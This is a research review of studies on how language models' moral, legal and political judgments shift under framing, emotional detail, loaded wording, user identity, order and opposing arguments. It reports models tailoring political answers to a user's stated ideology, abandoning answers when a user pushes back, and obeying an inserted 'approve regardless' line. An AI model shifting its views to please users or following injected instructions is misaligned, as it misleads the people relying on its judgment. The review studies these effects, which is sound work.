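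The models passed only 82.2 per cent of the checks in which the evidence changed. Most of the failures were in two grade appeals, where the models responded correctly about half the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent of the time in four of the loan and triage cases. The grade appeals are therefore weak evidence that the models resist emotion, because a model that often overlooks a relevant document may overlook a sad story for the same reason. The mortgage result is much stronger evidence.

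The rules also stated that hardship stories were inadmissible, so the models may have ignored the stories because they were told to. Chun and Elkins tested this by deleting those rules and placing the story among the facts of the case. Approval then rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. The interval is consistent with no effect and with an increase of nearly 6 points.

### Hostages, screams and relatives

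Sauter and Schirmer took 302 dilemmas from an existing collection. In each, one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill". They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma and reviewed the variations by hand. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

| Variation | Change to the hostage dilemma | Average shift in models | Average shift in people |
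|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" | about 10 points | 8.3 points |
| Suffering | A recording carries the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" | about 6 points | 10.5 points |
| Relationship | The hostages are "your family" | about 5 points | 12.2 points |

Each shift is the average increase in how often the judge chose to break the rule. The figures for models cover the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations, while those for people come from a survey on 20 dilemmas.

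Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders, which limits the effect of label and position biases. In the original dilemmas, 19 models usually kept the rule. All 22 moved towards breaking it under each kind of variation, mostly by 5 to 15 points, though some shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.1 moved by only 4 to 5 points. Qwen3-8B moved by 17.5 points when the text spelled out benefits, and by 11.6 points when the researchers let it reason first.

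None of the variations changes only the emphasis. Turning a stranger into a relative changes a fact, and many people believe they owe their family more than they owe strangers. "Further crimes by the gang" is a new reason to kill the leader. The screams come closest to changing only the emphasis, since a reader could already guess that hostages are terrified, but they still add detail. In Hwang and colleagues' study, by contrast, vivid retelling changed no more verdicts than paraphrasing did.

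Sauter and Schirmer had no control that added morally irrelevant text. The variations on benefits and suffering added 10 to 12 words to descriptions of about 36 words, so the extra length may itself have affected the answers. Most models usually kept the rule, so if the longer text made their answers more random, they would have broken it more often regardless of what the added words said.

Their results suggest that randomness explains only a small part of the shift. They fitted a line across the models for each variation, and for suffering it was roughly

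share breaking the rule = 0.12 + 0.87 × original share

A model that originally broke the rule 40 per cent of the time would therefore break it 46.8 per cent of the time, a rise of about 7 points. Extra randomness pulls answers towards 50 per cent. With the same slope, randomness alone would give a line of 0.065 + 0.87 × original share, which would raise the model's share to 41.3 per cent. On this estimate, randomness accounts for about 1 of the 7 points.

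### Do people shift in the same way?

The survey had 132 participants, most of them Europeans under 35. Each person saw one version of each of 20 dilemmas. All three variations made people more willing to break the rule. The relationship had the largest average effect and the benefits had the smallest, which is the reverse of the order in most models. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and participants were told to follow their gut feeling, which may have strengthened their response to suffering and family.

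Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas does not imply that its judgments shift as theirs do. GPT-4.1, for example, agreed with people on half of the original dilemmas, but the correlations between its shifts and theirs were −0.12 for benefits, 0.15 for suffering and 0.28 for relationship. OpenHermes, a small model built on Mistral 7B, agreed with people on 35 per cent of the dilemmas, but its correlations were 0.52, 0.61 and 0.18 respectively.

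These examples show that a model can have one kind of agreement without the other, but the two are related. Models that agreed more with people at the start tended to change their judgments more like people did. Across all 22 models, the correlation between a model's original agreement and the average of its three correlations is about 0.6. Part of this may be mechanical, because if a model and most people already favour breaking the rule in a dilemma, neither has much room to move further.

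The survey is also too small to measure the shift on a single dilemma precisely. About 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the standard error of the shift is about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that matched people's true shifts perfectly would correlate only modestly with estimates this noisy.

### One word of emotion

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added much less text. They took 4,678 one-line descriptions of contested actions from r/AmItheAsshole and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, a person buys a purebred puppy "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 7. Four people did the same for 100 of the descriptions.

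The table shows the average change from the original rating. The last column is the difference between the two emotional versions.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
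| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make actions more acceptable to models and negative emotions make them less so. Only four of the seven models show the full pattern. In two others, both kinds of emotion raised the rating. This may be because adding the emotion often turned a fragment such as "buying a purebred puppy" into a full sentence. The study had no version with a neutral word in place of the emotion to test this. The gap between ratings of the positive and negative versions is a better measure because both versions went through the same rewriting. That gap is large in the two smallest models and close to zero in Gemini 3 Flash.

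Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what a person deserves, in groups of four similar claims. For instance, someone can reasonably expect their boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their birthday, but not because they cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to all four claims sometimes led a model to rate the unreasonable ones above the reasonable ones. This happened in 3 or 4 per cent of groups for GPT-5.1 and in up to 20 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

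Saim and Jiang report that people showed no such pattern, but four raters are too few to establish this. One rater responded as most models did, and another rated actions 0.85 points more acceptable when the narrator felt a negative emotion. Each person also rated all three versions of a description, so they may have noticed what had changed.

An emotion word can also be evidence about the narrator. Remorse raised the models' ratings despite being a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them. Someone who feels remorse at least recognises that the act may be wrong. Some rewrites used phrases such as "out of anger" or "out of love", which state a motive, and it is normal to judge an act partly by its motive. The reversals in the dinner example are harder to defend, because cheating on someone is not a reason to expect dinner from him, whatever the narrator's mood.

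### Endorsement without a reason

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested prompts stating that experts, or most people, favoured one of two answers. These statements added no argument or detail about the case. Nine models gave 972,000 responses to factual and moral questions with such a statement, which favoured the right answer in some prompts and the wrong one in others. The right answers to the moral questions came from the labels of ETHICS, an existing benchmark.

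Kim and Flanigan measured how often a helpful nudge corrected a wrong answer and how often a misleading nudge overturned a right one. With strongly worded nudges, the average rates on factual questions were 40.2 per cent for corrections and 31.8 per cent for overturned answers. On moral questions, they were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan then divided the first rate by the second for each model. The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones, so they call the models' moral judgments "direction-blind".

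But the models' original answers to the moral questions were right only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The ratio of 1.04 is therefore almost inevitable, because a model whose answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels should be no more likely to keep the answers that happen to match them. Kim and Flanigan checked that the result was not due to low confidence or to questions that divided the models. Neither check solves this problem, because answers can be confident and shared by other models but still be unrelated to the labels.

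Accuracy this low is surprising for models such as GPT-4o, which scored 48.6 per cent. In a test by Sauter and Schirmer, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 71 per cent on one part of ETHICS, though only about 50 per cent on two others. The conversion to two-option questions may have made the scores understate the models' ability.

On average, models changed more than a third of their moral answers when told, without being given reasons, that experts or most people disagreed. Llama 3.1 70B changed only 10 per cent and GPT-4o 13 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini changed 68 per cent. Deferring to experts can be sensible, especially when one is unsure. The persuasion cues in everyday disputes changed far fewer verdicts, though some of them also cited other people's opinions.

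### Why do hardship stories fail where other additions work?

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3 8B were tested in both of the studies that seem to conflict. Hardship stories did not measurably change either model's decisions in Chun and Elkins's cases, but added text moved both models towards breaking the rule in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas. The tasks therefore probably explain the difference. Chun and Elkins's main cases have explicit rules, a correct answer and a clear outcome, and the added stories are deliberately irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas without an obvious answer and added text that bears on the choice.

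The fact that a question has a correct answer seems to do little by itself to keep models' judgments stable. Misleading nudges overturned almost a third of the models' correct answers to Kim and Flanigan's factual questions. Saim and Jiang's claims about what people deserve also had agreed answers.

An explicit rule seems to affect models more than emotional detail or added considerations do. A few of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas contain a direct command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these dilemmas, the variations changed people's judgments a great deal but barely changed the models'. Models also responded strongly to instructions in Chun and Elkins's study, where adding a line telling the model to approve regardless raised approval from 33.8 to 84.8 per cent. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the line.

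The rule probably works by determining the answer. Deleting the ban on hardship stories made little difference, but the threshold of 680 was still there and left the model with no judgment to make. The same could be true of the dispute over the flat. The daughter's tears are irrelevant if a model has to apply a rule that allows notice after three missed payments, but they may matter if it has to say whether the owner is doing wrong.

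This suggests that stories should have more effect when a rule requires judgment, and there is slight evidence that they do. Chun and Elkins tested three borderline cases. In one, a student had finished 40 per cent of an assignment, and the rule required "substantial progress". A hardship story raised approval by 8.2 points on average, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. Approval rose by 50 points for Llama 3 8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so it must have fallen slightly on average across the other six models. Each model gave only about 20 answers per version. In the borderline loan case, the applicant only just met every numerical criterion, and the models approved the loan every time, with or without a story. A narrow margin therefore isn't enough for a story to change the decision if the rule still gives a definite answer.

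Sauter and Schirmer's results also suggest that close cases explain only some of the reversals. Models that were more often undecided on the original dilemmas tended to reverse their verdicts more often. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided and still reversed many verdicts when the text stressed suffering or benefits.

It is harder to tell how much depends on whether the added text carries evidence, because none of these studies adds the same relevant detail to a case both with and without a decisive rule. Chun and Elkins came closest when they had another model write stories that hinted at evidence. The stories raised approval by 0.3 points, but the interval (−6.7 to +7.9) is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

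Chun and Elkins also tested five immigration cases, where hardship stories raised approval by 0.8 points overall. Six of the eight models showed no change, and most of the effect came from Llama 3 8B, which also failed more than half of the checks that changed the evidence. In a case testing the rule that asylum applicants must file within 365 days, accounts of torture and persecution changed none of the models' decisions. Chun and Elkins take this as a sign of robustness, and under the rule in the prompt it is. But they acknowledge that a story this extreme can imply a claim to a legal exception. If an application were late and the law allowed an exception, an officer who gave the account no weight would be overlooking evidence.

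## Do policy judgments shift with the terms and premises of the question?

A question about public policy usually contains few facts. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Britain should arm Ukraine doesn't describe the war first, because they expect the chatbot to have that information already. Any emphasis has to come from the question itself, such as the term used for the war or the premises included.

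Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a set of questions called POLI-SHIFT to test both. It covers ten contentious topics, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Not every topic applies in every country, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. Seven open models and three closed ones (available only through their developers' services) answered each question five times, on a five-point scale and in free text of up to 50 words. A panel of three models placed the free-text answers on the same scale. A higher score means more support for the paper's "pro" side, which is broadly the liberal one. Questions from national election surveys served as a neutral control.

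### Loaded terms

In the terminology test, each question proposes the same policy in two versions, one in the vocabulary of its supporters and one in that of its opponents. In one pair, the model rates how far it agrees with British military aid to Ukraine. The supporters' version uses "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the opponents' version uses "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

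Across all ten models and both formats, answers were 0.74 points more favourable to the pro side when questions used that side's terms than when they used the opposing side's. That is about three-quarters of the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". The effect was largest for Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28). It was about the same for all three countries.

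When the terms changed, the open models supported the opposite side in 16.9 per cent of pairs and the closed models did so in 4.2 per cent. The figure for the closed models comes almost entirely from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed 20.9 per cent of its multiple-choice answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed at most 0.9 per cent of theirs.

Reversals were rarer in free text than in multiple choice. For the open models, the rates were 9.8 per cent and 24.0 per cent. This may be because agreeing with a statement means accepting its vocabulary as well as its policy. A model that supports arming Ukraine might be less likely to agree with a sentence about "the Kiev regime", but in free text it can support the aid in its own words.

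The study has no paraphrase baseline, so we can't subtract the effect of ordinary rewording, but the direction of the reversals is a good substitute. Rewording with no political slant should produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. In free text, 7.2 per cent of all pairs reversed in the direction the terms slant and only 0.3 per cent in the opposite direction.

These pairs are not logically equivalent, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and "regime" suggests that the government lacks legitimacy. Of the five kinds of change between prompts, this one is closest to adding an interpretation.

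In the dispute over the flat, an added interpretation could reasonably count as evidence, because the model has no information about the tenant except the prompt. But a model already has a great deal of information about the war in Ukraine, and the word "unprovoked" adds almost nothing to it, though it does reveal something about the person asking. A shift in the model's policy view is therefore harder to defend than a shift in its judgment about the flat.

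### Loaded premises

The premise test produced a larger average effect, 1.14 points. But this is the mean of 0.73 points in multiple choice and 1.55 in free text, and the two formats measure different things.

In the multiple-choice format, the model rated its agreement with separate claims. One pro-side claim was that immigrants "contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits", and one anti-side claim was that immigration "depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers". Both could be true, and neither is about what immigration policy should be.

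To put the answers on one scale, the researchers reversed the scores for the anti-side claims, so that an agreement of 4 became a stance of 2. If A_pro and A_anti are the average levels of agreement with the two sets of claims, the measured effect is

effect = A_pro − (6 − A_anti) = A_pro + A_anti − 6

The effect therefore rises whenever a model agrees more with either set. A model that answered 4 to everything would show an effect of 2 points just by accepting some compatible claims. The terminology test avoids this problem because both versions propose the same policy, so a general tendency to agree raises both scores equally and cancels out.

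The open models' average agreement was 4.29 with the pro-side claims and 2.47 with the anti-side claims, which gives an effect of 0.76. On average, they agreed with the liberal claims more firmly than they disagreed with the conservative ones, which a model with a completely fixed political view could also do. In about a fifth of topic-country combinations, the open models agreed with both sets of claims, and these cases account for 38 per cent of the effect.

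In free text, the premise became part of the question, so the model had to explain *how* immigrants contribute more than they receive, or *how* immigration depresses wages. A model that answers the question as asked, in 50 words, will probably describe the supposed mechanism, and the judges will probably score the answer as support for that side. The large effect in free text therefore suggests that models often answer without challenging a contestable premise, which is a problem for users who don't realise the premise is contestable. The effect doesn't show that the model would recommend a different policy.

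The premise test changes the policy question itself, so it can't isolate the effect of an added argument. Researchers could isolate that effect by putting each premise in front of the same question, such as whether the country should admit more immigrants.

### Movement from the neutral questions

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also compared the framed questions with the survey questions. Pro-side wording moved the average stance 0.74 points up from the survey answers, while anti-side wording moved it only 0.23 points down. (The 0.74 matches the average terminology effect by coincidence. This one covers terms and premises together, and leaves out Gemini, which gave too few usable answers to the survey questions.)

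The paper suggests that models may respond differently to signals that match their existing stance, but its design can't test this. Its results don't show that models are three times as receptive to liberal framing as to conservative framing.

The control is the weak point because the survey questions are not neutral versions of the framed ones. The American survey's climate question, for example, asks whether to increase federal spending on the environment, cut it or keep it the same. Models also answered the survey questions only in multiple choice, whereas the averages for the framed questions include free-text answers. If neutral versions of the framed questions had scored just a quarter of a point higher than the survey questions did, the two shifts would have been the same size. The gap between the two framed versions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the control.

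### A policy already in place

A policy question can also mention whether the policy already exists. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, tests how this affects chatbots' advice. In one of its dilemmas, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

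Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 such dilemmas and tested each one at every whole-number trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent. Six chatbots recommended going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent of the time when it was new. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

Because the trade-offs cover the whole range evenly, these averages give a rough estimate of the largest loss a chatbot would accept for a plan. Suppose that it accepts a plan up to some maximum loss and rejects it above that. On average, it would then adopt a new plan that meant losing up to 34 per cent and keep an existing one that meant losing up to 70 per cent, so being already in place would raise the limit by 36 percentage points. The limits must vary a lot between dilemmas, since the chatbot in the turbine example rejected a new pause even at a loss of 1 per cent.

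ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this does not mean that a go-ahead was 7.5 times as likely. The two percentages give odds of 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33 and 0.34/0.66 ≈ 0.52, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher, presumably because it comes from a statistical model that compares similar dilemmas with each other.

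Changing whether a policy already exists changes the facts, not just the emphasis. The difference is often relevant, because repealing a policy can disrupt people who have adjusted to it, and its survival is some evidence that it works. A sensible adviser could therefore support keeping the turbine pause if it were already in place, but not support introducing it.

But these reasons justify only a limited difference. Operators can probably start or stop a seasonal pause fairly cheaply. It is hard to see why an adviser should reject a new pause that reduces the emissions savings by 35 per cent but keep an existing one that reduces them by 70 per cent. If these rough figures are anywhere near right, much of the gap looks like a bias.

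Some of the apparent preference for the status quo may be a bias towards the word "no". In the turbine example, "no" preserves the status quo in both versions, so the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas would produce the same pattern. But University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes the chatbots as saying "yes" to existing plans 70 per cent of the time, so some versions may have asked whether to continue them. Asking both whether to keep each existing policy and whether to repeal it would separate a bias towards a word from a bias towards the status quo.

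People also favour what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy by Changing the Process of Opinion Formation* (2023), a large representative sample gave a town layout designed for walking and cycling lower ratings when told it was planned than when told it was already in place. Nobody seems to have given people the turbine dilemma, so it is unclear whether the chatbots' lean is stronger than people's.

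### Who is asking

When a model's judgment shifts towards the loaded words in a question, it could be responding to the politics those words suggest the user holds. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the effect of user identity separately by putting a short biography of the user before an unchanged survey question. The biographies varied the user's stated ideology, race, gender, age and education.

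Ideology had by far the largest effect. The table compares the gap between liberal and conservative users with the gaps produced by the questions. All figures are in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, free text | User's stated ideology, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 1.69 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
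| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 2.21 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.69 | too few answers |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.79 | too few answers |

A model can be steady under one kind of change in wording and not under another. Qwen responded less to loaded terms than any other open model, but more to the user's stated ideology than any other model. Gemini was the steadiest under loaded terms and among the least steady under loaded premises. A single score for "political suggestibility" would hide these differences. Newer models aren't always steadier. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users grew from about 1.11 points in Gemma 2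 to 1.47 in Gemma 3, while the effect of terms in multiple choice barely changed.

The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 is less certain than most because the model at first declined 17.9 per cent of the questions that came with a biography, and it declined more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. Comparing only the questions it answered for both groups gives a similar gap of 0.58.

Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a more realistic test than telling the model a user's race, age and ideology, since few people start a conversation that way. Princeton researchers ran the test in the last days before the midterm elections with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant's account received the same political questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations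 on and twice with it off. Two judge models then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale.

In preliminary results, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point, when memory was on. This shift is far smaller than the gaps in the table, but the scales and questions differ, and ChatGPT had to infer the user's politics from earlier conversations. The test may also understate the effect of identity, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

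The slant came from emphasis, as the answers did not differ substantially in their sources or tone. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of American conversations in its consumer app, although about 5.75 per cent touched on politics or social issues.

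Every participant in the Princeton audit sent the same words, so its result doesn't include any effect of loaded terms. In ordinary use, a person's past conversations and choice of words tend to reflect the same politics, so they would often shift the model's answers in the same direction.

### Developers' own tests

Developers also test their models' political answers, but they don't all vary the same thing. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* introduced a test whose prompts range from neutral to emotionally charged. Each prompt came with a reference answer showing what neutrality should look like, according to AI News' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*. A grading system marked answers down for five faults: belittling the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, refusing to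 engage, and asymmetric coverage, which MediaPost describes as emphasising one side where several perspectives are warranted.

According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, the company's models stayed close to neutral on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less measured bias than earlier models. The summary gives no threshold for acceptable bias.

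Anthropic has used a method called Paired Prompts since February 2025 and described it in detail that November. The method gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the answers. One request might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. A pair passes if a language-model grader finds that the model treated the two requests even-handedly.

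Graders can disagree about whether a pair of answers passes. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and the original grader differed most over Llama 4's answers.

Recent even-handedness scores are close to the maximum. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three Claude 5.5 models, including Haiku, scored 99 per cent in October 2026. The machine-run site could not find how many pairs the test contained or which model graded them. It also tried 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. A sample this small can't confirm a score of 99 per cent, since even 36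 passes out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent.

Yet Haiku 5.5 also moved by 1.18 points in free text when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed the premise. The two results are compatible because a model can be even-handed and still change its stance. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a model that scores 4 for a liberal user and 2 for a conservative one treats them symmetrically, but its stance has moved by 2 points. If it scores 4 for both, it hasn't moved, but the conservative user could fairly complain that it favours the other side.

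Symmetry is the right standard when people ask for persuasive essays, since they want help with an argument, not the model's verdict. It is too weak when they ask what the government should do, because a model that told each user their side was right could do well on a test of symmetry alone. OpenAI's test should catch at least the cruder forms of this, since it counts amplifying the user's slant as a fault.

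## What happens when a model sees both frames at once?

A mediator who wants a model's opinion on the flat could paste both accounts into one prompt. The experiments on emphasis gave models one account at a time, and nobody seems to have tested what happens when a model reads two accounts together that contain the same facts but stress opposite sides. In experiments with people, Chong and Druckman varied both the strength of opposing frames and how often each one appeared, but no test of language models appears to have done this. Most of the related experiments on models give them opposing arguments.

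### What the human results predict

When frames competed, Chong and Druckman's participants were influenced more by how strong a frame was than by how often it was repeated. If models respond the same way, a model that reads two equally persuasive accounts of the flat should reach roughly the same verdict as it would from a plain list of the facts, whichever account comes first.

The analogy breaks down because the model is given the facts on both sides. Participants who saw only the free speech story had to think of public safety on their own, but a model that reads only the tenant's account still learns about the owner's mother and the care home. No term is missing from the weighted sum, so emphasis can change the judgment only by changing how much each term counts.

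A model given a single account with all the facts is therefore more fairly compared with people who have heard both sides than with people who have heard only one. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing has a small effect on people who hear both sides, so a model that follows the emphasis looks worse by this comparison.

Another difference is that people who see the frames weeks apart may favour the second because the first has faded. A model still has the first account in its prompt when it reads the second, so fading doesn't explain a preference for the later one.

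Extra information doesn't reliably remove a framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read cards with further details before deciding whether to take a gamble, with the choice worded as a gain or a loss. The gap between the two wordings shrank to within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Ten combinations still showed a framing effect, and six were inconclusive. But the study tested equivalence framing rather than a change in emphasis. Most of the added details also counted against the gamble, so the cards were not neutral, and they did not present the opposing frame.

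### Strong and weak advocates

The closest test is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 legal appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning, then read the facts and one argument for each side and named a winner. The two arguments always came from different models. Each writing model was equally likely to argue either side, so it would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments.

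In the most lopsided pairing of authors, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger author won between 63 and about 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. For judges that were large commercial models, the range was roughly 66 to 79 per cent. Each of these judges also clearly favoured one party in around three-quarters or more of the appeals, whoever wrote the arguments, which limited how much a better advocate could gain. This is a little like Sniderman and Theriault's finding that people who heard both sides followed their own principles more closely.

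A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by who wrote the arguments. But it changed its first verdict in 82 per cent of cases when it read only an argument against that verdict. When it read both arguments and Suttle and Lillis swapped their order, the winner changed in 58 per cent of cases, not clearly different from a coin toss. So opposing arguments can appear to cancel out either because a model weighs them well or because it answers almost at random.

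Suttle and Lillis picked authors that had already differed in persuasiveness in preliminary tests, so, unsurprisingly, some kept winning. Every judge read only one argument per side, so the experiment cannot be used to compare a strong argument with a weak one made twice.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, instead varied the number of arguments but not their strength. They asked nine models to take sides on contentious American issues after reading no arguments, arguments from one side only, three arguments from one side and one from the other, or equal numbers from each. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether historic statues should come down. It answered yes every time after reading only arguments in favour, and 93 per cent of the time when one opposing argument was added to three in favour. It answered no 97 per cent of the time after reading only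 arguments against, but only 59 per cent of the time when one argument in favour was added to three against.

A single argument sometimes outweighed three on the other side. When given only three arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed it in every answer. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law in 7 per cent of answers. The added argument may have been strong and the other three weak, in which case Chong and Druckman would expect this result. Alternatively, the model may have returned to its default answer once the prompt was no longer one-sided.

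Three separate arguments may also deserve more weight than one argument repeated three times. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) comes closer to testing repetition, though on factual questions. Models that had read balanced, conflicting evidence changed their answers much less often when given more evidence, but redundant evidence still had some effect.

There is little sign of backfire. Triedman and Shmatikov found some shifts away from the side the arguments favoured. The largest was a 12-point rise in Llama 3.1 8B's support for banning TikTok after it read only arguments against a ban. With 90 answers in each condition and hundreds of comparisons, a few shifts of that size could well arise by chance. The prompt also contained no opposing frame, so even a real shift would not be the kind of backfire that Chong and Druckman saw.

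Hwang and colleagues put two frames into one prompt, but apparently both pushed against the model's first verdict, as in their single-frame tests. Value-laden narration alone flipped 39.9 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts, compared with 28.1 per cent when combined with vivid detail and 30.6 per cent when combined with a changed time horizon. Oddly, adding a second frame on the same side seems to have weakened the first. A different mix of the four domains wouldn't explain this, because value-laden narration alone flipped at least 38.0 per cent of verdicts in every domain, though a different selection of cases within the domains might. The result doesn't show how the model responds to frames that oppose each other.

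### Does the first or the last account win?

Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in every case that had paired GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o. The swap changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. They conclude that the effect of order goes well beyond ordinary randomness, because judges that read no arguments gave their usual verdict on a case 71 to 97 per cent of the time.

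That comparison understates the noise floor. A model that gives its usual verdict 92 per cent of the time can disagree with itself on a second run in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of cases. By this count, the order made no clear difference in five of the twenty set-ups, including both versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed 11 per cent of their verdicts. It did make a difference in most of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 16 to 18 per cent, when noise would account for at most 10. (Noise may be higher once a prompt contains two opposing arguments. Only rerunning the same full prompt would tell.)

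The judges differed in which position they favoured. According to the paper's table, two set-ups clearly favoured the first party and five the second, with Mistral Small choosing the second 65 per cent of the time.

Order can also affect human judgments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates picked the correct side 63 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This implies that they chose the first speaker in about 61 per cent of debates, a stronger lean than in all but one of Suttle and Lillis's set-ups. The tasks differ, but an order effect in a model does not by itself show that it judges worse than a person.

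Order effects can fade as a debate continues. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), model debaters' early positions were further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were much the same regardless of who had spoken first. A model that gives its verdict immediately after reading two accounts has no later rounds in which the order effect could fade.

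An average can also hide order effects that run in opposite directions. *Silent Arbitration* gave models two opposing roles of equal authority and tried both orders. On a scale from −2 to +2, swapping the roles moved the average answer by only 0.105, and answers that took a side favoured the first-named role 52.5 per cent of the time. The shifts were much larger within individual pairs. Models leaned towards the first role when the pair was a buyer and a seller (a shift of 0.83) or a risk-taker and a risk-avoider (0.64), but towards the last when it was a conservative and a progressive (0.32) or a Kantian and a utilitarian (0.30). Ignoring direction, the average shift across the eight pairs was 0.34, about three times the pooled figure. Because the models were told which roles to take, these results may not predict how a model treats two accounts of a case, but they are a good reason to report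 order effects issue by issue.

### A reply from the user

A model often sees opposing views one after the other, when a user disagrees with its answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models judge the two views differently when they see them together. Eight models answered factual multiple-choice questions. For each answer, the researchers found a conflicting answer from another model, along with its reasoning. They presented the conflicting answer either as the user's reply or next to the original answer in a new prompt that asked which was more accurate.

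The models adopted the rival answer in 56.1 per cent of conversations but in 43.6 per cent of side-by-side comparisons. GPT-4o mini was the exception, adopting it in 37.6 per cent of conversations and 46.1 per cent of side-by-side comparisons.

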